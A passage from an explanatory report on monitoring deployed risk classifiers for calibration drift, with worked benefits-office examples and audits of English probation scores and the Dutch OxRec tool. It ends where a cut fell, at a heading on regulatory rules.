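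In both years, the top 10% of patients by predicted risk included about 48% of those who went on to have the outcome, so the ranking had hardly worsened. But the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, mostly during the pandemic. A service that always flags the same number of people will have more false positives when fewer of them have the outcome. The average predicted risk stayed at 3.7%, so the O/E ratio fell from about 1.0 to 0.8. A new intercept would have corrected the average prediction but not changed which patients were in the top 10%.

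The most detailed comparison of these measures is *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), which covers about 370,000 cases at two German hospitals. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on earlier years and tested them on each later year up to 2021. No AUC changed significantly, but at the community hospital the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted probabilities. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, the sepsis curve moved slightly. The kidney-injury curves did not move at either hospital.

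The researchers suspect that the labels caused the difference. The kidney-injury labels came from laboratory values, while those for delirium and sepsis came from billing codes, which depend on coding policy. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they ruled out two others, because neither shrinking the kidney-injury data nor making the injury artificially rarer produced a similar shift.

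At the community hospital, the share of patients who would have triggered a sepsis alert also rose, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Alerts probably rose because staff were recording more observations per patient. Net benefit did not change significantly, partly because an alert threshold of 2.67% implies that missing one case is as bad as 36 false alarms. Five extra alerts per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit only slightly, but nurses would have had 45% more alerts to answer. At another hospital, alerts from a sepsis model more than doubled during the pandemic, and the hospital switched the model off.

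Sometimes the organization causes the drift itself. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model of suicide risk in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who later showed suicidal behaviour. In February 2021, the centre began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136, though it was still only 22 among the original kind of patient.

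### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Suppose the benefits office also uses its scores to predict next year's overpayments. It sends the 1,500 claimants who score above 25% a reminder to report changes in pay, and the reminder prevents half of their overpayments. Only 15% of the claimants scored at 30% are then overpaid, and 20% of those scored at 40%. The scores were right about what would have happened without a reminder, but they now look far too high. The AUC appears to fall from 0.73 to 0.64.

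If the office recalibrates on these records, every score falls below the threshold, so the office stops sending reminders and the overpayments come back. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model built before anyone acted on its predictions estimates the risk without that action, and nobody observes how the people who got help would have fared without it. Davis and colleagues face the same ambiguity at Vanderbilt, where the O/E ratio of a readmission model may have begun to fall. Either better care or worsening calibration would produce that trend.

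The office could resolve the ambiguity by withholding the reminder from a random 300 of the 1,500 claimants. If the scores are still right, about 100 of the 300 (33%) will have an overpayment, with a margin of error of about five points. That is easy to distinguish from the 17% among people who got the reminder. Withholding the reminders would lead to about 50 overpayments that they would have prevented. A hospital can't run this test by withholding treatment from patients with suspected sepsis. It can record who received treatment and when, but estimating the risk those patients would have faced without treatment requires assumptions that the hospital can't confirm from the records.

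### Outcomes recorded only for some people

The office finds out whether a claim was overpaid only by inspecting it. If inspectors open only claims that score above 25%, the office learns nothing about the other 8,500. The overpayment rate among claims scored at 10% could triple to 30%, high enough to make them worth checking, and the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio calculated from inspected claims would still be 1.

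To detect this, the office has to check a random sample of low-scoring claims. Suppose it checks 425 of the 8,500, or one in 20, and finds 25 overpayments. Each overpayment found represents 20, so the office estimates 500 overpayments below the threshold, as many as the scores predict. The 95% interval is about 340 to 730.

These checks cost the office 32,500 more than they recover, nearly two thirds of what the classifier gains. The office could instead concentrate its checks on scores just below the threshold, where an error is most likely to change a decision. Checking 150 of the claims scored at 10% would cost about 9,000. The office would still need to check a few of the claims scored at 5%, which would otherwise go unobserved.

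### Outcomes that take years

An agency that predicts reoffending within three years must wait three years to learn whether a score was right. The August 2024 review of PATTERN, for example, covered people released in fiscal 2019. The data used to train a model are even older. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, a model built on those data is calibrated to the middle of the period. If the agency then waits three years for the last outcomes, the model is five and a half years out of date when it is finished.

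An agency can include recent releases by comparing their early outcomes with the outcomes expected by that point. Counting everyone without a rearrest as a success would make the scores look too high, because someone released six months ago has had little time to be rearrested. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison with an average three-year risk of 45%, and in past groups 40% of the three-year rearrests came in the first year. The agency should then expect 180 rearrests in the first year. If it sees 220, the O/E ratio is 1.22, with a 95% interval from about 1.08 to 1.37. This gives the agency a warning two years before the full three-year results, though the cause could be faster arrests rather than more reoffending.

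Another approach combines people at different stages of follow-up. Suppose that last year, police rearrested 20% of people in their first year after release. Among those who had reached their second or third year without a rearrest, the shares were 15% and 10%. Together, these rates give a three-year risk of

1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 39%

This estimate uses only last year's events. The 39% is a forecast for people leaving prison now, and it assumes the rates for each year after release will stay as they are. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar method, temporal recalibration, for diseases with improving survival. Their method fits the model to all the data but sets the overall level of risk from a recent period.

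### Observed over expected, month by month

The simplest monitor is the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) for each period. If the office's inspectors check 125 claims a month, they should find about 42 overpayments. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the 95% range for the monthly ratio is about 0.75 to 1.25 because of chance. The range narrows to 0.86 to 1.14 for quarterly figures and 0.93 to 1.07 for yearly ones. Longer periods reveal smaller errors but take longer to reveal large ones. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a project on patients with COVID-19, had the same trade-off and used the latest 2,000 patients.

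The office should also calculate the ratio for scores near the threshold and for each large group of claimants. PATTERN's racial gaps, for example, widened for some groups between reviews and narrowed for others.

A calibration curve that updates with every case gives a more complete picture. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, maintain such a curve by a method called online stochastic gradient descent. In its simplest form, the curve is the logistic regression used for the calibration slope, with intercept a, slope b and fitted probability q. After each outcome y, which is 1 or 0, the program makes a small correction:

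new a = a + η × (y − q)

new b = b + η × (y − q) × s

Here, s is the log-odds of the score, and η sets the size of the correction. If η is 0.01 and the curve starts on the diagonal, an overpayment in a claim scored at 30% raises the curve at that score to about 30.3%, while a sound claim at the same score lowers it to about 29.9%. Over hundreds of claims, the curve moves towards the current rates, and the old rates gradually stop affecting it.

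Davis and colleagues combine the curve with an adaptive window to detect when miscalibration has increased. The window holds recent prediction errors and grows while they look stable. After each new case, the program compares the older and newer parts of the window. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The office can then use the remaining cases, which come from after the change, to recalibrate the classifier.

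### Tests that allow constant checking

An office that tests its scores every month will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Dividing the 5% among 12 tests solves the problem for one year, but the office then acts only if the monthly ratio falls outside about 0.64 to 1.36. An office that plans to keep its classifier indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide by.

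A test based on betting removes this limit. Suppose the office suspects that its 30% scores have become too high and that the true rate is 20%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time inspectors check a claim scored at 30%, it multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 if they find an overpayment, and by 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 if they don't. If 30% is correct, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

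0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 1.14 = 1

The stake therefore has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the office raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, it can check the stake after every claim for as long as it likes and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true rate has fallen to 20%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 120 checks, which takes six weeks at about 83 such claims a month.

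This bet works well only if the office guesses the direction and rough size of the error. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) develops a version that learns what to bet on. It converts each prediction and outcome into a number between 0 and 1 that shows where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution, then ranks that number among all the earlier ones. Every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed, so when some ranks become more common, it bets on them and its stake grows. Because nobody knows when a change will begin, it spreads its stake over all possible starting dates.

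Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. ADWIN, an older adaptive-window method, raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams and had shorter average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. But ADWIN does not guarantee a limit on false alarms over an unlimited period, and its low rate was measured only over the 2,500 cases before each change.

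At 125 checks a month, the office would need about 15 months to check 1,919 cases. Detection could take even longer, because the simulation predicted a continuous quantity, which carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome. The method tests only whether calibration has changed, so it raises no alarm if a classifier stays as miscalibrated as it was at the start, and it may raise one if calibration improves. The test also takes longer to detect a change after a long stable period.

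### A few outcomes and many predictions

Most agencies score many more cases than they can check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing outcomes and correct its guesses with a few real ones. Suppose a second model reads the payslips for 1,500 unchecked claims and reports an overpayment in 12% of them. On 100 randomly chosen claims that inspectors also check, it reports 10%, but the inspectors find 14%. The office adds the difference to the first figure:

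12% + (14% − 10%) = 16%

The estimate is right on average even if the second model is bad, because the checked claims reveal its bias. A better second model makes the estimate more precise. Zhang and colleagues apply the same correction to the classifier's average error, and they weight the second model according to how well its past predictions matched the real outcomes.

In one test, on images that slowly became noisier, each step supplied one real label and 15 unlabelled images. The true error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the real labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised one. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only real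 labels at about step 530. The combined method therefore shortened the delay in both tests, but most of the delay remained.

An agency should also check the monitor's settings. In most of these tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays. Their monitor tracks the average error since deployment. If a classifier performs well for 24 months and its error then jumps by ten percentage points, the average takes another 24 months to rise by five points. The agency would have to restart the average periodically for a tool in long use.

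### What the inputs alone can't show

Many monitoring systems track only the inputs, since these are available immediately. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of an input in two periods. If 40% of claimants used to report monthly earnings below 1,000 and 70% do so after a new form appears, the statistic is at least 0.30. This would expose within days that claimants were entering weekly earnings instead of monthly ones, long before inspectors had closed any files.

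But input monitoring can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. When employers begin to report pay directly, claimants may still enter the same rent, household and earnings on their forms. The scores don't change either, so their monthly average looks normal. Without outcome data, no analysis of the forms would show that a quarter of the predicted overpayments no longer occur.

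Input monitoring can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Kolla and colleagues found that 19 inputs to the veterans' score had shifted noticeably, such as the number of clinic visits and hospital stays. Retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that staff also watch for new guidelines, software and data standards. At the benefits office, someone who knows the form will change next month can prevent an error that a statistical test would detect only afterwards.

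### When to recalibrate and when to retrain

An agency can update its classifier on a fixed schedule or wait for a monitor to trigger an update. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared such policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict default from ten inputs, using loans issued before 2010, and tested each policy on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They recalibrated with isotonic regression on the previous year's loans and retrained on loans from the previous three years. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

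| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Mean Brier score | Yearly variation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly variation is the average change in AUC plus the average change in ECE from one year to the next. Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy because it varied least and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. The evidence for that preference is weak, because they chose the trigger levels using the same nine years they report results for, and the 95% intervals for variation overlap almost completely. Low variation also isn't clearly a benefit, since the measure counts improvements as well as declines, and a classifier that was equally wrong every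 year would score zero.

For an agency that needs accurate probabilities, yearly recalibration did better than the triggered policy, with an ECE of 0.026 against 0.032. It is unclear which was cheaper, because the triggered policy's reported cost is 12, but one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 at the stated prices. The extra 5 may be the initial training, which the other policies also needed but which is missing from the costs of the first two. Retraining also improved the ranking, which recalibration couldn't do, and the triggered policy got more than half of that improvement from a single retraining.

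The trigger does nothing while the inputs look stable, however large the calibration error becomes, so it would miss the change caused by employers' reports. The study treats each year's defaults as known before the next year begins, but a borrower can default years after taking out a loan, so a lender would have to recalibrate on older outcomes.

Evidence from medicine also supports frequent recalibration when risk is changing. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel compared updating strategies on survival after lung transplants between 2010 and 2015. Frequent recalibration performed best and depended least on the choice of interval and window. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a fall in the yearly event rate from 5% to 2%. An AUC-like measure of ranking averaged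 0.81 for every strategy, including no updating, but the calibration intercept of the model without updates moved steadily away from zero.

However, when the event rate in that simulation stayed constant, updating the model made its calibration worse than leaving it alone. Each update fits some of the noise in the latest cases. Isotonic regression is especially prone to this, which may explain why yearly recalibration made the loan model's results vary more.

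These results suggest that the benefits office should check calibration on a fixed schedule but update the classifier only when it finds an error large enough to affect decisions. If the O/E ratio has changed and the AUC hasn't, the office can start by adjusting the intercept. If the AUC has fallen, it should consider retraining, and if a form has changed, it should fix the data before changing the classifier. Before any update, it also has to check whether its own actions caused the apparent error.

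### Prediction sets under drift

Drift also undermines conformal prediction, because its guarantee requires new claims to be exchangeable with the ones used to set the cut-off. With a 90% target, the office's prediction sets contained the true label for every sound claim but for only 20% of claims with an overpayment. If the base rate doubles from 10% and nothing else changes, coverage falls from 92% to

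0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 20% = 84%

The sets themselves give little warning. The share of claims with both labels in their set rises only from 5% to 6.7%.

Some versions of the method protect against particular kinds of drift. Using a separate cut-off for each label preserves coverage when only the base rate changes, because claims with the same true label still look the same as before. If the mix of cases has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not, the office can give more weight to past claims of the kinds that have become more common, provided it has a good estimate of how much more common they are.

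Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the kind of drift. It adjusts the permitted error rate, α, after each outcome:

new α = α + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when one set in ten misses. Adding up the adjustments over T claims gives

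average miss rate − 0.10 = (first α − last α) / (γ × T)

When α falls to zero or below, the prediction set includes every label and can't miss, so α can never go far below zero. If α starts at 0.10, the miss rate over 1,500 claims is therefore at most 10.7%, no matter how the data drifts.

This adjustment restores coverage only as an average over time. After a sudden change, the prediction sets may miss the true label too often for several months, then include both labels for nearly everyone until the average recovers. They may also keep missing more often for the self-employed than for employees. The adjustment also depends on learning outcomes promptly, so an agency that predicts reoffending within three years would be reacting to sets it issued three years earlier.

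Selective records also distort the miss rate that the adaptive rule uses. At the original base rate, the office's sets miss 800 overpayments, or 8% of all claims. Inspectors find only 300 of them, because the other 500 are in unchecked claims below the threshold. If the office counts every unchecked claim as sound, it records a miss rate of 3%, and the adaptive rule shrinks the sets even though they have almost no room to shrink. To estimate the true miss rate, the office needs the same random checks of low-scoring claims that it needs to monitor its scores.

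## What audits of probation risk scores in England and the Netherlands found

The British Ministry of Justice compared the risk scores of people on probation in England and Wales with what those people later did. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security checked whether the software behind a tool called OxRec followed its intended formula. Both audits found serious errors in scores already in use.

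Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, tested eleven scores on 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. The outcome was proven reoffending, meaning an offence within two years that led to a conviction or caution by November 2022. Staff use such scores to decide how closely to supervise people and whom to offer rehabilitation programmes.

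Seven of the eleven scores were rated "well calibrated". The table shows six scores in use, with figures from the main study and the Ministry of Justice's technical appendix to *Revalidation* (2024).

| Score | People | Predicted | Proven | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending (OGRS3) | 77,870 | 50.3% | 46.5% | None ("well calibrated") |
| Violence (OVP1) | 42,408 | 36.9% | 36.7% | None ("well calibrated") |
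| Serious violence | 77,870 | 1.63% | 1.68% | None ("well calibrated") |
| All serious reoffending (RSR) | 77,870 | 1.76% | 2.19% | Small |
| Contact sexual offences (OSP/C) | 5,921 | 1.05% | 2.16% | Very large |
| Indecent images of children (OSP/I) | 5,921 | 0.84% | 1.50% | Large |

The two sexual-offence scores cover only men with a record of sexual offending. The contact score predicted about 62 reoffenders among 5,921 men, but 128 reoffended. The images score predicted about 50, but 89 reoffended. The developers had built both scores using data on men assessed no later than March 2008.

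The images score still ranked men very well, with a C-index of 0.857. The C-index is a version of the AUC that allows for people leaving the study early. The contact score's C-index was only 0.676, down from 0.763 in research published in 2021. Recalibration could therefore correct much of the error in the images score, but the contact score also needed to rank men better. At the same time, the ministry published a companion study of both scores to find the cause of the problem and improve them.

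RSR adds up the scores for serious violence, contact offences and images, so errors in those scores carry over into it. But more than half of its shortfall arises because the contact score is not calculated for women or for men without a sexual record, who made up about 200 of the roughly 330 people who committed a contact offence. Correcting the contact score for the men it covers would not reduce this part of the shortfall.

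### How the ministry rated the scores

Craik and colleagues counted a score as well calibrated if the gap between its average prediction and the actual rate was not statistically significant at the 5% level. They rated significant gaps by how far the actual odds differed from the predicted odds. If the actual odds were less than 25% higher, the score still counted as well calibrated. Miscalibration was small from 25%, moderate from 50%, large from 75% and very large from 100%, with equivalent limits when the actual odds were lower than predicted.

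Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, this test can miss a serious error in a small sample. Of the 296 Asian men in the study, six had a proven contact offence, while the score predicted three or four. Their odds of such an offence were about 70% higher than predicted, within the range for moderate miscalibration, but the gap wasn't statistically significant, so it counts as good calibration.

The images score received a good rating for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity men, although there were no proven offences in any of the three groups. There were too few cases to tell whether the score deserved that rating. With no offences among 296 Asian men, for example, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, three times the predicted 0.38%.

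Using odds also makes the scheme lenient towards errors in common outcomes. If a score predicts 50%, the actual rate can be from about 44.5% to 55.5% without counting as miscalibration. OGRS3 received the best rating although it overpredicted by 3.8 percentage points, or nearly 3,000 people, while the contact score received the worst for being 1.1 points too low, or 66 men. Being strict about rare and serious offences makes sense because a gap of one point can mean that the risk is double the prediction. But neither rating shows whether the error changes how staff treat anyone, which depends on where the thresholds are.

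### Errors by band and group

The ministry divides each score into bands, and the table compares the bands of the two sexual-offence scores. The predicted rates are approximate because they are calculated from the actual rates and the gaps that Craik and colleagues report.

| Score and band | Men | Predicted | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: low | 1,504 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Contact: medium | 2,783 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
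| Contact: high | 1,406 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Contact: very high | 228 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Images: low | 4,792 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Images: medium | 896 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Images: high | 233 | 5.8% | 15.5% |

Men in the medium band of the contact score reoffended slightly more often than the score predicted for men in the high band. The images score predicted about 14 reoffenders among the 233 men in its high band, but 36 reoffended. These men made up only 4% of the total but accounted for more than half of the shortfall in predicted reoffenders.

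OGRS3 was rated good, but its error was larger for people without a full assessment by probation staff. Among people with a full assessment, it predicted that 58.4% would reoffend, and 57.4% did. Subtracting this group from the total leaves 34,559 people without a full assessment. The score predicted that about 40% of them would reoffend, and about 33% did. This is a small miscalibration on the ministry's scale, but the ministry rated only the total and the assessed group. OGRS3 is the only score for general reoffending in use, so staff have no alternative for people without a full assessment.

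Even the average for assessed people understates the errors, because they partly cancel out across risk bands. In the lowest band, OGRS3 predicted that 14.3% would reoffend, and 16.9% did. In the high band, it predicted that 63.1% would, and 60.7% did.

The serious-violence score was almost exactly right on average, but it underestimated the rates for Black people and people of mixed ethnicity. It predicted 1.74% for white people against an actual rate of 1.64%, 1.70% for Black people against 2.66%, and 2.08% for people of mixed ethnicity against 3.30%. PATTERN's violence tool also underestimated the risk for Black men relative to white men. Differences in policing and prosecution may explain part of the gap, because the outcome measured is a proven offence.

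These results describe people at the start of supervision. Craik and colleagues also tested everyone on the probation caseload on 30 June 2018, many of whom had already gone months without reoffending. OGRS3 does not account for those months, and overpredicted reoffending by 13 to 17 points in the medium, high and very high bands. The service normally calculates this score only at the start, so the error would matter only if staff began to rescore people partway through a sentence.

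About a fifth of the 81,258 people returned to prison for some other reason before they had a proven contact offence or reached the end of the two-year follow-up. Half of them did so within 73 days. The calibration figures don't adjust for this lost follow-up time, so the contact score probably underpredicted by more than the table shows. The same problem could account for some of OGRS3's apparent overprediction.

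### OxRec in the Netherlands

OxRec, developed at the University of Oxford, estimates a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. Its weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. The three organizations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018 for their advice to prosecutors and courts. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, including age, time in detention, drug misuse and income. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectorate of Justice and Security, 2026).

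Before the launch, the developers tested the formula on records of 15,401 Dutch people. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The predictions were much too high, so the developers multiplied them all by a constant to match the Dutch average. This test could not reveal mistakes in the probation service's own software, which nobody had used yet.

The Inspectorate compared that software with the published formula and found several faults:

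- The software swapped the formulas for people in detention and people not in detention. It scored the first group too low and the second too high.
- It treated people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, they happened to get the right formula.
- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending, so people who misused drugs scored too low.
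- It had no field for severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and scored everyone as if they had none. People with such an illness therefore scored too low.

The probation service had also removed migration background as an input, to avoid discrimination. The software then applied 30.75% of that input's weight to everyone, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The Inspectorate objects that a developer who drops an input has to estimate all the other weights again, since each depends on the rest.

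Eleven of the 13 remaining inputs were defined differently from the Swedish ones. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. The service could have refitted the model to the Dutch cases it had collected since 2018, but it never did.

### How many Dutch scores were wrong

To estimate the effect of the faults, the Inspectorate calculated correct and faulty scores for all roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs. It then counted how often the faulty score fell in the wrong category. For general reoffending, the categories are low (under 30%), medium (30% to 50%) and high (over 50%).

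| Category given by the faulty software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The 21% is a share of possible combinations, with rare combinations counted the same as common ones. The Inspectorate did not recalculate any actual reports. Press coverage nevertheless presented the figure as a finding about real people. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that the service may have misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice reports.

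The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the simulation, 75% of the general predictions were too low, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rest were too high, by 6.2 points. Three of OxRec's four categories for time in detention are for six months or more. If the simulation gave all four equal weight, three quarters of its combinations describe people with these long detentions, whose scores were too low because of the swap. The swap made scores too high for suspects who had not been detained, and they may be far more common in practice. The study therefore shows that the faults caused large errors, but not that most real scores were too low.

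The service could measure the effect of the swap and the wrong drug weight by running its saved inputs through corrected software, but this would not show the effect of the missing field for severe mental illness.

### The replies and the suspension

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid responded in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The probation service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the date of the letter. Staff still assess the risk of reoffending, using a structured questionnaire and other means, such as a second opinion from a colleague. The service wants to resume using OxRec after verifying all the software and examining whether using neighbourhood and income as inputs is discriminatory. ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* reported that Jessica Westerik,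 speaking for the three organizations, called the findings confronting and valuable.

The Inspectorate had warned the service in July 2025, seven months before the suspension. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked why the service hadn't stopped sooner. State secretary Van Bruggen answered that the service first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice.

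The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025. Correcting the swap alone would have created a new error, because people detained for less than six months would then have been scored with the formula for people not in detention. The ministry mentions several other adjustments in its letter but does not list them.

Van Bruggen also told parliament that nobody can determine afterwards whether the faults changed any advice or sentence, because each report depends on human judgement. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec's assessments. A spokesperson for the Dutch Council for the Judiciary said that judges weigh all the facts and never rely on probation advice alone, according to ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

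The Dutch probation service still uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no faults in how the software calculates their individual scores. But nobody has checked whether the main one, STATIC-99R, is calibrated in the Netherlands, and the service has no evidence that the other two work there. Staff see only a category, which is easy to misread because "high" starts at a 19.6% risk on STATIC-99R but at 50% for general reoffending on OxRec.

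### OxRec in England

Researchers have also tested OxRec on 1,770 people released from prison in England, 43% of whom reoffended within two years. The AUC was 0.71, but the predictions were systematically too low. After the researchers updated the model, it was well calibrated. At a threshold of 40%, it flagged 77% of those who reoffended and 46% of those who didn't.

The original formula's scores were too high for the Dutch sample and too low for the English one, although they ranked people about equally well in both. Correcting the scores for one country would have increased the error in the other. An agency that imports a tool therefore needs local outcome data to set the level of its scores.

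### Which checks would have caught the faults

| Fault | Routine check | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec's swapped formulas and wrong drug weight | Calculate a few cases by hand | Before the launch in 2018 |
| OxRec's missing field for severe mental illness | Compare the software's inputs with the published model | Before the launch in 2018 |
| OxRec's Swedish weights and changed definitions | Calibration curve and AUC on Dutch cases scored by staff | One or two years after launch, plus time for convictions |
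| British sexual-offence scores too low | Observed-to-expected ratio, overall and by band | Two to four years after each intake |
| British serious-violence score too low for some ethnic groups | Observed-to-expected ratio by group | Two to four years after each intake |

The Inspectorate found that OxRec's software never gave exactly the intended probability. Because the formula was public, a tester could have discovered this in an afternoon, without outcome data, by checking a few invented cases in a spreadsheet.

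An analyst could have detected the swap from outcomes, but only later and only by looking at the two groups separately. According to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry's research centre measures reoffending every two years, with separate figures for people leaving detention and people finishing community service or supervision. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of the first group and about 34% of the second have new contact with the justice system within two years.

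Suppose OxRec predicted 43% for people leaving detention, whose true rate was 48%, and 40% for people finishing supervision, whose true rate was 34%. If the groups were the same size, the average prediction would be 41.5% and the actual rate 41%, so the tool would look almost perfectly calibrated overall. Measuring each group's rate to within three points takes about 1,000 people, and the service scores that many in just over a week.

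The wrong drug weight would have been much harder to find this way. It lowers a risk of 40% to about 38%, so an analyst would need outcomes for nearly 3,000 people who misuse drugs to detect the gap. Even then, the analyst could not tell from the data whether the cause was a typing error or a real change in behaviour.

The ministry could detect the problem with the British scores only from outcomes, but it had plenty of cases. About 1,000 men with a sexual record enter supervision each month. The contact score would predict that 10 or 11 of them will reoffend, but at the actual rate 21 would, a difference too large to be chance. The delay came from waiting two years to see who reoffended and about two more for convictions.

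The ministry's tools also give one-year probabilities. Checking these after one year, plus another year for convictions to come through, would halve the wait. Some convictions would still be missing, so this check could show that a score underpredicts but could not confirm that a seemingly accurate score is correct.

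## What a report to public decision-makers contains and what the rules require

An official who buys a classifier, renews its contract or relies on its scores should know what staff will do because of a score, how often past scores were right about similar people, and what result would make the agency stop using the classifier. A supplier's claim of "85% accuracy" provides none of this information. With 10,000 claims and 1,000 overpayments, a classifier is 85% accurate if it makes 1,500 mistakes of any kind. If all 1,500 are needless checks, the benefits office finds every overpayment and gains 150,000. If 500 are needless checks and 1,000 are missed overpayments, the office finds no overpayments and loses 50,000.

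### A one-page report

The table is a report on the office's four-score classifier, and the office would attach the calibration curve to this report. O/E is the ratio of observed to expected overpayments, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an inspector checks a claim |
| Threshold | 25%, because a missed overpayment costs 300 and a needless check 100 |
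| Outcome | An overpayment that an inspector found and recorded; inspectors miss some |
| Test data | 10,000 claims at this office, all checked, January to June 2026; none used to build the classifier |
| Software test | 20 invented claims calculated by hand; all scores matched |
| Observed share at each score | At 5%: 5% (4.5 to 5.5). At 10%: 10% (8.6 to 11.6). At 30%: 30% (27 to 33). At 40%: 40% (36 to 44) |
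| O/E, all claims | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) |
| O/E, employees | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| O/E, self-employed | 1.71 (1.59 to 1.83) |
| Yearly gain over checking nobody | 50,000: a loss of 6,000 on employees and a gain of 56,000 on the self-employed |
| Referred to an inspector | 15% of claims: 11% of employees' and 32% of self-employed people's |
| Last check | 30 September 2026: 121 overpayments in 375 checks, O/E 0.97 |
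| Review if | Quarterly O/E is below 0.86 or above 1.14, or the claim form or software changes |
| Suspend if | Quarterly O/E is below 0.75 |

The 900 checks on employees lose money and the whole gain comes from the self-employed, but this is not visible in the overall ratio. If the office checked employees only at scores of 40% or higher, and the self-employed at 10% or higher, it would make 1,200 checks instead of 1,500 and gain 63,200. It would also inspect 47% of self-employed claimants and 4% of employees. The director has to decide whether that is acceptable, and would not know about this choice without the group results.

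The suspension trigger is set at the point where the average check starts to lose money. Checks break even when 25% of them find an overpayment, and the scores predict that 33% will, so the trigger is a ratio of found to predicted overpayments below 0.75. A sound classifier would fall below that level by chance less than once in 1,000 quarters. The limits for a review are narrower, and a sound classifier would cross them about once every five years. A high ratio leads only to a review, because it means the checks are finding more overpayments than predicted.

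The office should also apply the suspension trigger to each large group. Among the employees it checks, inspectors find 210 overpayments a year where the scores predict 300, a ratio of 0.70. Under its own rule, the office should stop using these scores to select employees until it has corrected the scores.

### Where calibration appears in the rules

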